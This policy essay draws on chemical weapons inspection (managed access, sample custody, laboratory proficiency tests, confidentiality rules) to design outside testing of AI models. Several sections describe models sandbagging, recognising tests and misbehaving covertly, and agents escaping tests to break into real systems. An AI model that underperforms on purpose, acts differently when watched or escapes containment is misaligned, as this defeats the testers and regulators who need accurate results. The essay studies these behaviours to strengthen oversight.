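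### Covering secrets without blocking the inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets during a visit mainly through managed access, in which the two sides negotiate how much inspectors see. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), contains the fullest rules. They apply to challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice at any site in another. British companies may use similar measures during routine visits.

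A site can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment with shrouds and log off its computers. It can restrict sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so inspectors don't learn what else the sample contains. It can ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings or rooms at random to inspect. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a particular area.

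A country that uses these measures must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to offer another way of settling the concern. It may not use managed access to hide a violation. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and go further only if they need to.

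The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because a plant that routinely covers things up will attract suspicion and more requests for information.

Random selection is the easiest measure to assess, because its chance of success can be calculated. Suppose a building has 40 rooms, two of them hide something, and inspectors choose 10. The chance that they miss both is

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56

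so they find at least one about 44% of the time. They would have to open 27 rooms to raise that to 90%. If eight rooms hid something, 10 choices would be enough to find at least one 92% of the time. Random selection is therefore good at catching widespread cheating and poor at finding a single hidden laboratory. The calculation also assumes that nobody moves anything after the inspectors choose, and that they recognise what they see.

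### Managed access to a model

Most of these measures have a plausible AI version:

| At a chemical plant | At an AI developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Take unrelated product plans out of the files that testers read | The developer decides what is unrelated |
| Shroud equipment | Let testers use the model through an interface that hides its design | Testers can't see what else the interface changes |
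| Log off computers | Give testers accounts that reach only the model under test | Other models stay out of sight |
| Report only whether listed chemicals are present | Answer yes or no to agreed questions, such as whether the training data included virology papers | Depends on who produces the answer |
| Let inspectors choose rooms at random | Let testers choose test records at random | Likely to miss a rare problem |
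| Admit one inspector | Let one tester read the training code at the developer's office | Nobody can check that person's judgement |
| Offer another way to settle the concern | Run the testers' own program on material they may not see | The developer could alter the program or its output |

Yes-or-no answers lose the most when carried over from weapons inspection to AI. At a chemical plant, inspectors can analyse the sample with their own equipment, whereas an AI developer often just states the answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful and discloses very little confidential information, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

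Random selection works with records much as it does with rooms. If a developer has altered 5 of its 1,000 test transcripts and testers read 100 at random, they have about a 41% chance of reading at least one altered transcript. If it has altered 50, the chance is over 99%. Because a file is easier to change than a room, the developer should hand over digital fingerprints of all 1,000 transcripts before the testers choose, so that they can detect any later edit.

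A bigger difficulty is that the Chemical Weapons Convention's protection for information "not related to chemical weapons" is hard to apply to AI models. A plant's secret catalyst usually has no bearing on whether the plant makes nerve agent, so the company can cover it without weakening the inspection. In an AI model, the valuable part is often also the dangerous part. For example, a developer wants to keep the methods that make its model good at finding software flaws from competitors, but a tester may need to understand them.

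This makes the duty to offer an alternative especially useful for AI. Suppose Larkmoor refuses to let testers retrain a copy of Swift. It could offer to retrain one itself, following the testers' instructions while they watch, much as plant staff take samples in front of inspectors. If it offered nothing, the testers would record the question as unresolved. Secure computing could make some of these arrangements safer by running the testers' program without either side seeing the other's secrets.

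### From ordinary queries to the weights

Testers can ask for much more access to a model than the ability to query it. The deepest access includes its weights, the numbers set during training that make up most of its files.

| Access | What testers can learn | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What users of the product could get it to do | Answers that a rival could use to train an imitation |
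| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | A more dangerous tool than the public product |
| Fine-tuning | What a thief or customer could bring out with more training | Ways to strip out safeguards |
| Internal activity | Signs that the model has recognised a test | Details of its design |
| Weights | Almost anything the developer's own researchers could find | The whole product, in a form that people can copy |
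| Training records | Which dangerous subjects the model studied | A recipe for building a similar model |
| Staff interviews | Abandoned tests, unreported models, reasons for decisions | Know-how, and employees who speak frankly |

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only query the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. The levels describe how deeply testers can look, but deeper access isn't always more dangerous. Querying a version without safeguards counts as black-box access, though a criminal might find it more useful than a view of the internals.

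Grey-box access, a modest step beyond queries, can help by showing testers the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer, a tester who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester could see that chance after asking once. This works less well for a long cyberattack, where success depends on many steps. An outsider can also use the probabilities to work out parts of the model's design.

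In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the security risks of different kinds of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They judged permission to change a model's internals the riskiest, because someone could plant a hidden flaw or remove safety controls. Ordinary queries were among the least risky overall, although they are a main route for people trying to get around safeguards. Read-only access to the internals carried a high risk of theft, and access to training data a high risk of helping someone build a similar model.

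These ratings are a reasonable starting point, but they are rough expert judgements, and Google supported the project. The matrix has no separate entry for a version without safeguards. The danger of changing a model depends heavily on the set-up, since a tester who fine-tunes an isolated copy can't affect the one customers use. Hurel and colleagues recommend this isolation, and accounts that expire automatically when the test ends. Automatic expiry serves roughly the same purpose as the British officials' check that inspectors have wiped their computers.

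The strongest reason for deeper access is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Testers can sometimes see this in its reasoning traces, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving several outside organisations direct access to these traces, which helped them identify deliberate underperformance and scheming that the answers alone might not have shown.

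A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its internal activity suggested that it had recognised the test in 6.5% of cases. When researchers in a joint Apollo and OpenAI project removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

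Apollo Research concludes that outside testers should by default get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers. Apollo tests models for developers, so it has an interest in the answer. Its evidence is also mainly about misbehaviour, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test won't necessarily hide its skill at chemistry. But equal access is a sensible default, because the developer then has to explain why outsiders should see less than its own staff.

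Charnock and colleagues suggest that required tests use black-box access for minor updates and grey-box access for models with much greater abilities. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" for developers today. They reserve white-box access for cases such as a large jump in ability where the release decision depends on the test. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

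The treaty's rule of starting with the least intrusive method would suit most models. Testers would first query a version without safeguards, then use more intrusive methods if the result was close to a threshold or hard to explain. But a model that hid its abilities well would score low and not be tested further. The regulator should therefore also choose some low-scoring models at random for more intrusive testing, as the OPCW does with low-risk plants.

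Testers should be able to interview a developer's staff alone, with a lawyer present if the employee wants one. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a representative of the inspected party, in this case a government official, to attend interviews. If an AI law copied this rule, the inspected party would be the developer, and an employee would have to describe a skipped test in front of a company representative.

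### Warrants, samples and the right to refuse

Inspectors' access also depends on national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a country to allow the "greatest degree of access" in a challenge inspection, but lets the country take into account its constitutional rules on property and searches.

The U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on conditions that included the president certifying that officials would obtain a warrant if an owner refused consent to an inspection, and that no sample taken in the United States would go abroad for analysis. Clinton gave the assurance about samples (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997), and Congress put both conditions into law the following year.

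Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the owner of a plant can withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, officials then ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly if they show, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the OPCW selected it properly. They don't need evidence of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection is meant to find out whether a suspicion is true, but it requires a criminal search warrant, for which officials must meet the demanding standard of probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

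The ban on sending samples abroad also means that other countries would have to trust American laboratories to clear an American company. When the OPCW has samples analysed away from a plant, the treaty requires it to use at least two approved laboratories, and for an American plant both would have to be in the United States.

The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The UK government tells British companies that treaty members cannot refuse one. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reported that supporters of the treaty thought the American power to block challenge inspections violated the treaty's basic premise. It added that this power and the sample ban could give other countries an excuse to do the same.

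An AI testing law could avoid many disputes over warrants by making access a condition of release. The developer would then have a commercial reason to consent, and testers working through an interface might never need to enter its offices. Officials would presumably still need a warrant to search for a model that the developer hadn't declared.

Other parts of the American law would be harmful if legislators copied them for AI. The law keeps research data out of chemical inspections unless the treaty requires access to it. Chemical inspectors can still see the production records they mainly need, but an AI developer's research data could include the training records and earlier test results that inspectors would need.

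A ban on sending model files abroad would interfere less with testing, because foreign testers can use a model remotely. But export controls like those the Commerce Department briefly placed on Anthropic's models can stop a foreign tester even when the files stay in the country. Governments that want to rely on each other's tests would need to agree in advance on how such controls apply to foreign testers. They would also need a narrow rule for military models, perhaps one that let a government send its own cleared testers but not skip the test.

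### Too late, too short or the wrong version

In arms control, inspectors notify the plant before a visit, and short notice helps them because its operators have less time to hide things. In pre-deployment AI testing, the developer chooses the release date and decides when to tell the testers. Short notice then hurts the testers, who need to have staff, computers and suitable tasks ready when the model arrives.

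AI testers also need more time than chemical inspectors. An OPCW team can finish in 24 or 96 hours because it follows a standard procedure and mostly checks existing records. AI testers have to work out how to get the best performance from a model nobody outside the company has used. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, because they lack time to adapt their methods or repeat failed tests.

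Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks. These figures may overstate the working time. The blogger miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that access seven days before launch doesn't necessarily mean seven days of testing.

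Twenty business days is about four weeks, so the June order's 30-day maximum would be roughly enough, but a developer could offer only three days.

Giving assessors more time can mean that they test a model the developer is still changing. OpenAI gave some outside assessors early versions of GPT-5 Thinking, which let them start sooner but made their results weaker evidence about the product that customers received.

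Suppose Larkmoor gives testers its general assistant, Heron, 20 business days before release. It sends a new version on day 8 and the final one on day 15. Larkmoor could truthfully say that Heron had 20 days of outside testing, but the testers would have had only six days with the version that went on sale.

A testing law should therefore start the testing period when the developer delivers the version it intends to release. Testers could prepare on an earlier version, and the developer could send its documents and test results in advance so that testers don't spend the first week reading them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate the work, as British chemical plants do for OPCW visits. Resident evaluators, who work at the developer all year, would know the systems before the test began.

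Not every late change should restart the whole test. If Larkmoor fixed a spelling error in Heron's instructions, a quick check would be enough. If it trained the model further or gave it new tools, testers would repeat the tasks that the earlier version had nearly completed, plus a random selection of the others. A marked improvement on either set would restart the 20 days. Without this rule, a developer could submit a weak version for testing and save its best training until afterwards.

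## Making sure a test result can be trusted

When OPCW inspectors report a banned chemical, the accused government may reply that somebody tampered with the sample or that the laboratory made a mistake. The OPCW has procedures for ruling out both. AI testers face similar objections, and they also have to worry that a model that failed a test may have been able to pass it.

### From the sample to the laboratories

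Inspectors analyse samples on site where they can. Their main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records a pattern of masses for each one. Software then compares each pattern with a reference database. According to a poster from the OPCW laboratory, inspectors split each sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected country, use two on site and set five aside in case the Director-General wants a second analysis done elsewhere.

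That opinion has to come from at least two designated laboratories, which have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation doesn't reveal which laboratories work on a case, so a government has less chance to put pressure on them.

The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal in which a laboratory in Singapore prepared a liquid containing a scheduled chemical, and the exercise leader split and sealed it. The samples went by cargo plane to Luxembourg and by road to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff checked the seals and weights. For each of three laboratories, the staff then packed a vial of the sample and two look-alikes: a control, which contained a chemical they had added, and a blank, which was a similar liquid with no scheduled chemical.

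The look-alike samples, the control and the blank, test the laboratory. If it misses the chemical in the control, it could have missed one in the real sample too, and if it finds something in the blank, its equipment is probably contaminated. In the rehearsal, laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States all analyzed both correctly. They also all found the same scheduled chemical in the real sample, but one laboratory found a second after concentrating the liquid, which shows that even competent chemists can disagree about traces.

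Custody is harder to establish when someone other than the inspectors took the sample. In 2025 Ukraine handed over seven items from a front-line observation post, including two grenades, soil and the remains of a drone. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) explains how its team checked the Ukrainian investigators' seals, examined the data embedded in their videos and interviewed six people without Ukrainian officials in the room. The team concluded that the chain of custody had held. Two designated laboratories, working separately, then found the tear gas CS or closely related compounds in the grenades and in soil beside one of them, though these results couldn't show who had sent the drone.

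The reference database held about 5,000 compounds in 2014 and has since reached version 28 (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW's laboratory and designated laboratories supply the data, outside experts check it, and a council of member states approves each addition. A plant could still be making a scheduled chemical that the database lacks, so laboratories also need chemists who can work out the structure of an unfamiliar compound.

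### Testing the laboratories

The proficiency tests use samples with known contents. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory has 15 days to report which relevant chemicals it has found. It must identify each one by at least two techniques and attach the data. It gains a point for each correct identification and loses one for each chemical it misses. It fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that isn't in the sample and couldn't have formed there.

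*Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024) describes the test from the point of view of Türkiye's designated laboratory, which Bekiroğlu Ataş heads. Each participant receives two sets, each containing a sample, a blank and a control. One or two of the added chemicals are often missing from the databases.

One designated laboratory prepares the samples and another helps to mark the results. The OPCW (2025) published a difficult round in August 2025, and the OPCW (2026) published a much better one the following March. Leaving out the laboratories that helped to run the tests, the ratings were:

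| Rating | Meaning | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical, with enough data | 2 | 12 |
| B | Identified all but one | 2 | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 8 | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 3 | 2 |
| F | Reported a false positive or missed the deadline | 2 | 0 |

The two rounds had different chemicals and different entrants, including some laboratories that weren't designated, so the improvement doesn't show the network got better. In the August round, at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that reported on time missed the same chemical. An Algerian laboratory identified six chemicals correctly but failed because it also reported one that wasn't there. In the March round, a Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but scored nothing because its data didn't support any of the identifications.

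To be designated, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and either three A's or two A's and a B in its last three tests. It can therefore miss only one chemical in three rounds. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Four of them are suspended and cannot receive real samples.

New tests take a long time to develop. The OPCW ran seven exercises and a trial on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024. It then ran a second trial on ricin, and still had no official test for toxins when that trial ended in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

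### Checking that the released model is the tested one

The digital fingerprint in Larkmoor's declaration serves the same purpose as the seal on a vial. The product also includes instructions, tools and safety filters, so the developer should fingerprint those too. The inspector still has to confirm that the computers serving customers are running the fingerprinted files.

Outsiders can use a product to partly check whether it runs the model that was tested. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) sent the same prompts to reference copies of Meta's Llama models and to services selling access to them, then tested whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. At 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed from the reference. A company may compress a model to save money, so a difference needn't mean fraud. With about ten answers per prompt, the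 method had a median detection rate of 77% across the alterations tested, so a single check would often miss a change. For a closed model, the regulator would also need access to a reference copy that the developer couldn't alter.

A stricter method is to rerun some of the developer's recorded work on trusted computers and compare the results. Chips don't always give exactly the same output for the same calculation. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this, but they think the method needs more research. They consider whistleblower programmes closer to ready, but how well these work depends on how many employees know about a deception and how loyal they are.

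For now, a regulator should compare the model's fingerprint at the start of the test with its fingerprint after release, then check the product's answers on dates the developer doesn't know in advance. This would catch careless substitutions of one model for another and make deliberate ones riskier.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the testers' term for trying to bring out a model's best performance. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how much a larger computing budget helps. The tests used a 32-step practice attack on a company network and a shorter one on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

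The number of attempts testers allow can greatly affect a result. Larkmoor's Swift tries each task up to 500 times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, Swift will succeed about 5% of the time when testers allow five attempts and more than 99% of the time when they allow all 500.

The best remedy is to give the model at least the budget and tools that a well-funded attacker would have, and to report results at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers haven't found the maximum and should say so. They can also use a control, as the chemists do, by running a model known to be able to complete the task. If that model fails, something is probably wrong with the test.

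Sending a model to two evaluators also helps. The OPCW needs two laboratories to agree before it can be confident that a chemical is present, but a regulator should accept that a model can complete an attack if even one evaluator gets it to do so, provided a check of the record confirms the success. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing an ability, both will miss it only 4% of the time, as long as their mistakes are independent. Evaluators who use the same software and techniques will tend to miss the same abilities.

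### Models that underperform

A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability on a test. A developer could arrange this to avoid restrictions, or the model could do it without being told to. Researchers at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested ways of detecting sandbagging in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained a set of models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to work out which ones.

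The second team couldn't reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones. Querying the models didn't work, and examining their internal activity was more promising but also open to deception. Further training worked best, and a single correct example of the task was enough for the underperforming models to consistently show their full ability. But some honest models also improved, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

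That is a serious problem for someone who wants to accuse a developer of cheating, but a smaller one for a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release. The regulator mainly needs to know what the model could do in the wrong hands, and someone who stole its files could also train it further. Testers should therefore retrain a copy, or watch the developer do so, and use the higher of the scores from before and after retraining. They would need correct examples of dangerous work, which they would have to guard closely. People had trained the models in the study to underperform, so a model that underperformed without such training might respond differently.

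A model can only underperform selectively if it can tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by showing models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The researchers had asked the models to judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would notice a test unprompted or act on that knowledge. But OpenAI's o3 misbehaved nearly twice as often when researchers removed its thoughts about being tested. Today's models are far more capable than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

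Testers can make their tasks more realistic, for example by building them from real usage records, but this gets harder as models improve. It also helps to monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes it is being tested, because testers then at least know which results to distrust.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this happening is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

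(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

A 1% upper limit on the success rate may not be very reassuring, because if users made a million similar attempts, nearly 10,000 could succeed. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no successes.

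The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model always did the same thing on a given task, the testers would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be 9.5%.

Recognition of tests does more damage. Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of the trials and deliberately fails those. In the others it succeeds at rate *q*, as it would in real use. Testers will see successes at a rate of only (1 − *r*)*q*, so 300 failures tell them that

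*q* < 0.0099 / (1 − *r*)

If the model recognises half the trials as tests, its success rate in real use could be as high as 2%. If it recognises 90%, the rate could be as high as 10%, and if it recognises all of them, the trials put no limit on the rate. Running 30,000 trials instead of 300 wouldn't help in that last case, because the model would fail them all.

At the 6.5% rate of recognition that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview, the limit would rise only from 0.99% to 1.06%. But the formula assumes that recognition is independent of how the trial would otherwise have turned out. If the model mainly recognised the trials in which it would have succeeded, even a 6.5% rate could hide every success. Testers should therefore publish the limit for several values of *r* and give their evidence for each.

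### From test scores to real harm

A model may do well on a test and still give little help to a criminal. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

Active Site, a research organisation, then studied whether models of that generation helped beginners in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), it randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a pooled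 estimate of its success was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So the high quiz scores greatly overstated what a beginner could achieve with the models' help, at least in that study. The range includes both a slight hindrance and a more than doubled chance of success. Trials like this are the best available way to find out what a quiz score means in practice, but they take months, and the models in this one were out of date by the time the results appeared. Regulators will have to use such trials to calibrate quick tests, and repeat the trials when models improve substantially.

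The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 broke into real organisations' systems, so at least some of the hacking ability that tests measure does carry over to real targets.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

The OPCW can grade a laboratory because it knows what is in the samples it sends. An AI equivalent would need models whose abilities the organiser already knows, which is possible if the ability is artificial. The organiser could invent a programming language, keep its rules secret and train some models to find flaws in programs written in it. A model without that training couldn't have learned the language elsewhere. Evaluators would get a short manual and some sample programs, and nothing in the test would be dangerous.

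| Planted model | What it tests | Evaluator's error |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skill and shows it readily | Whether the basic method works | Reports no skill |
| Has the skill but needs good tools or many attempts | Elicitation | Reports too little skill |
| Has the skill but underperforms in some conditions | Detection of sandbagging | Accepts the low score |
| Never had the skill | False alarms | Reports a skill that isn't there |

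The organiser would mix these models with ordinary assignments so that evaluators didn't know which were planted. Evaluators would have the usual 20 business days, and a separate body would mark their reports. As with the Hungarian laboratory, an evaluator that gave the right answer without supporting records would get no credit.

The organiser should publish each evaluator's rates of missed capabilities and false positives separately. Automatically failing chemists for any false positive makes sense because their mistake could lead to an accusation against a state, but the same rule would encourage AI evaluators not to report doubtful results. Missing a dangerous capability should count at least as heavily as a false positive.

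Small rounds would prove little, because an evaluator that found the skill in all ten models that had it could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for the 300 trials. It would have to succeed 59 times in a row to bring that limit below 5%. The organiser would therefore have to pool results over several rounds, as the OPCW does with its three-test rule. It would also have to keep making new models, because evaluators would learn to recognise old ones.

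The main weakness of testing evaluators on models with planted skills is that a skill added by special training may be easier or harder to draw out than one a frontier model picked up naturally. An evaluator with a good record on planted models could still do badly on frontier models, so the test would be better at exposing incompetent evaluators than at guaranteeing good ones. It would still be useful, and the OPCW's slow progress on toxins is a reason to start trial rounds before a law depends on them.

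### A capability has no chemical formula

The strongest objection to all this is that AI capabilities, unlike chemicals, have no fixed identity. Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, is the same compound wherever and whenever it is tested. A model's capabilities depend on its tools, its budget and the person using it, so two careful evaluators can reach different results without either making a mistake.

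Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no test for detecting harmful outcomes in advance comparable to the one inspectors used under the 1987 missile treaty. Those inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did so by measuring neutrons, and trained experts could check the measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz also argue that methods for examining a model's internals are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

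A regulator can argue that it doesn't need a fixed quantity, because it can certify that an evaluator followed a sound procedure and require the result to include the test conditions and the uncertainty. Chemists already do something like this when they find nothing, because their result holds only down to a certain concentration. In the 2003 rehearsal, the laboratory that concentrated its sample found a chemical that the other two had missed.

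Positive results are easier to verify than negative ones. If a model completes an attack on a practice network, anyone with the records can check that it did. To trust a negative result, evaluators need to know what the test could have missed. A chemist can measure a test's detection limit by adding known amounts of a substance to a control sample. An AI evaluator can only check the test on models with a deliberately planted capability, and can't be sure that newer tools won't reveal capabilities it missed.

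An evaluator reporting a negative result should therefore give the test conditions, the model's measured performance and the evaluator's own miss rate, rather than simply declare the model safe. For Heron, the evaluator might report that version 3.1 completed at most 4 of 10 steps with a specified set of tools and 100 million tokens per attempt, that its score was still rising at that token limit, and that the evaluator had missed 6 of the last 60 planted skills. The result should also have an expiry date.

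## Keeping trade secrets and test secrets confidential

Inspectors who have seen a plant, or testers who have used a model, could reveal the owner's secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this risk mainly through rules for staff and documents. Nuclear weapons specialists built instruments that hide most of what they measure, and several organisations are now trying something similar with AI tests.

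### How the OPCW handles a secret

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, sets out the basic rules. A longer policy (OPCW, 2017) gives the details.

OPCW inspectors may request only the information they need for their mandate, and they are not allowed to record anything unrelated that they happen to see. If an inspector at a pesticide plant wants a process flow diagram to check that the equipment matches the declaration, the company can show the diagram on site and keep it locked up there, so the OPCW never holds a copy. The inspection report contains only facts relevant to compliance, and staff can put it into a less sensitive form before it goes to other governments.

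Confidential information that does reach The Hague has one of three classifications:

| Level | Harm if it leaked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a country or a company | Routine confidential letters, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their results, site photographs, lists of customers and the amounts they bought |

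The government that supplies the information chooses its classification level and can give an annual declaration any of the three. If an inspector learns something sensitive that nobody has classified, they must treat it as Highly Protected. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the government sets a limit, and staff need the government's written consent to lower the level.

A document's classification level determines how carefully staff handle it. People may read it only if they need it for their work, whatever their rank. Each authorisation to see Highly Protected information must be in writing. The OPCW records every access, and a government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its confidential information.

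The OPCW shares confidential data more freely with member states than with its own staff. Its policy is to assume that each state needs the data that shows whether the others are complying, so it routinely passes on declarations, within limits that the treaty sets for each type of plant. The OPCW (2008) told governments to deliver confidential papers by hand, by appointment, to two members of staff, and not to use email, post or couriers. But once governments have copies, the OPCW relies on each of them to protect the data and can only ask how they do so. An AI regulator shouldn't adopt this approach to sharing, because Larkmoor would have good reason to object if details of Swift went to more than 190 governments.

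OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex also imposes a general duty of secrecy with no end date, so a former inspector who sold a formula in the sixth year would violate the annex but not the agreement. Five years is probably long enough to protect most AI training methods, which go out of date quickly, but it is too short for a test question that explains how to fix a problem in growing a virus.

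### When something leaks

The Director-General must investigate when a government alleges a leak. An accidental disclosure counts as a breach, and carelessness that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation even if no information gets out. The Director-General can discipline current staff, bar former staff from working for the OPCW again or withhold some of their financial entitlements. If the matter is serious, the Director-General can also waive a person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

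A commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions, handles disputes between a member state and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it can only make recommendations, although two member states in dispute with each other can agree to binding arbitration.

The annex also says that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff. A company whose process leaked could ask its government to complain, but it couldn't expect the OPCW to pay for the loss.

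The best-known breach involved the OPCW's own findings. An internal engineering assessment that disputed parts of the official account of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public in 2019. Investigators appointed by the Director-General concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had violated their confidentiality obligations. Their supporters called them whistleblowers, but the Director-General rejected that description. The case shows that rules meant to protect companies also restrict inspectors who disagree with a finding.

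Secrecy agreements also can't stop outsiders from stealing information. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters.

Greco (1991) found in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that allegations of misconduct by staff of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, had been few and not very significant. A bigger concern by then was that the agency gave too little early warning of nuclear proliferation, and Greco thought that overly strict secrecy could undermine confidence in a treaty.

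### Instruments that hide most of what they measure

Some secrets are too sensitive for inspectors to see, however carefully they would handle them. Inspectors can instead use an instrument that shows whether the inspected party is complying and reveals as little else as possible.

The OPCW's analysis software can run in a "blinded" mode that reports only matches with the relevant chemicals in its database. This keeps a product's recipe hidden, but a new nerve agent could also go unreported.

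Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors also used neutron measurements to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25. The two missiles had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different neutron patterns. Greco notes that the treaty let only the inspected side operate measuring devices, at the inspectors' request. The inspectors could see the readings because the measurement was too crude to reveal how a warhead worked.

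Confirming that a sealed container holds a real warhead takes a more detailed measurement, which could reveal the design. An information barrier is a device or procedure that takes such a measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, often a red or green light. Specialists have developed two methods:

- An attribute check tests for agreed properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than a set amount. It needs no reference warhead, but a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass.
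- A template check compares the object with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It's harder to fool, but the two sides first have to agree that the reference warhead is real, and then keep the recording secret.

American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on attribute checks from 1996, and American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. American laboratories also built template devices. Inspectors have not yet used either method to confirm warheads under a treaty. One difficulty is that the owner has to be sure the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure it isn't rigged to show a pass. The two sides can build several identical devices, choose one at random to use and take another apart to inspect it.

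In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They used a zero-knowledge protocol, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose neutrons beamed through a genuine warhead would add 640 counts to one detector and 310 to another. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with 360 and 690 counts. If the warhead is genuine, both finish at about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape.

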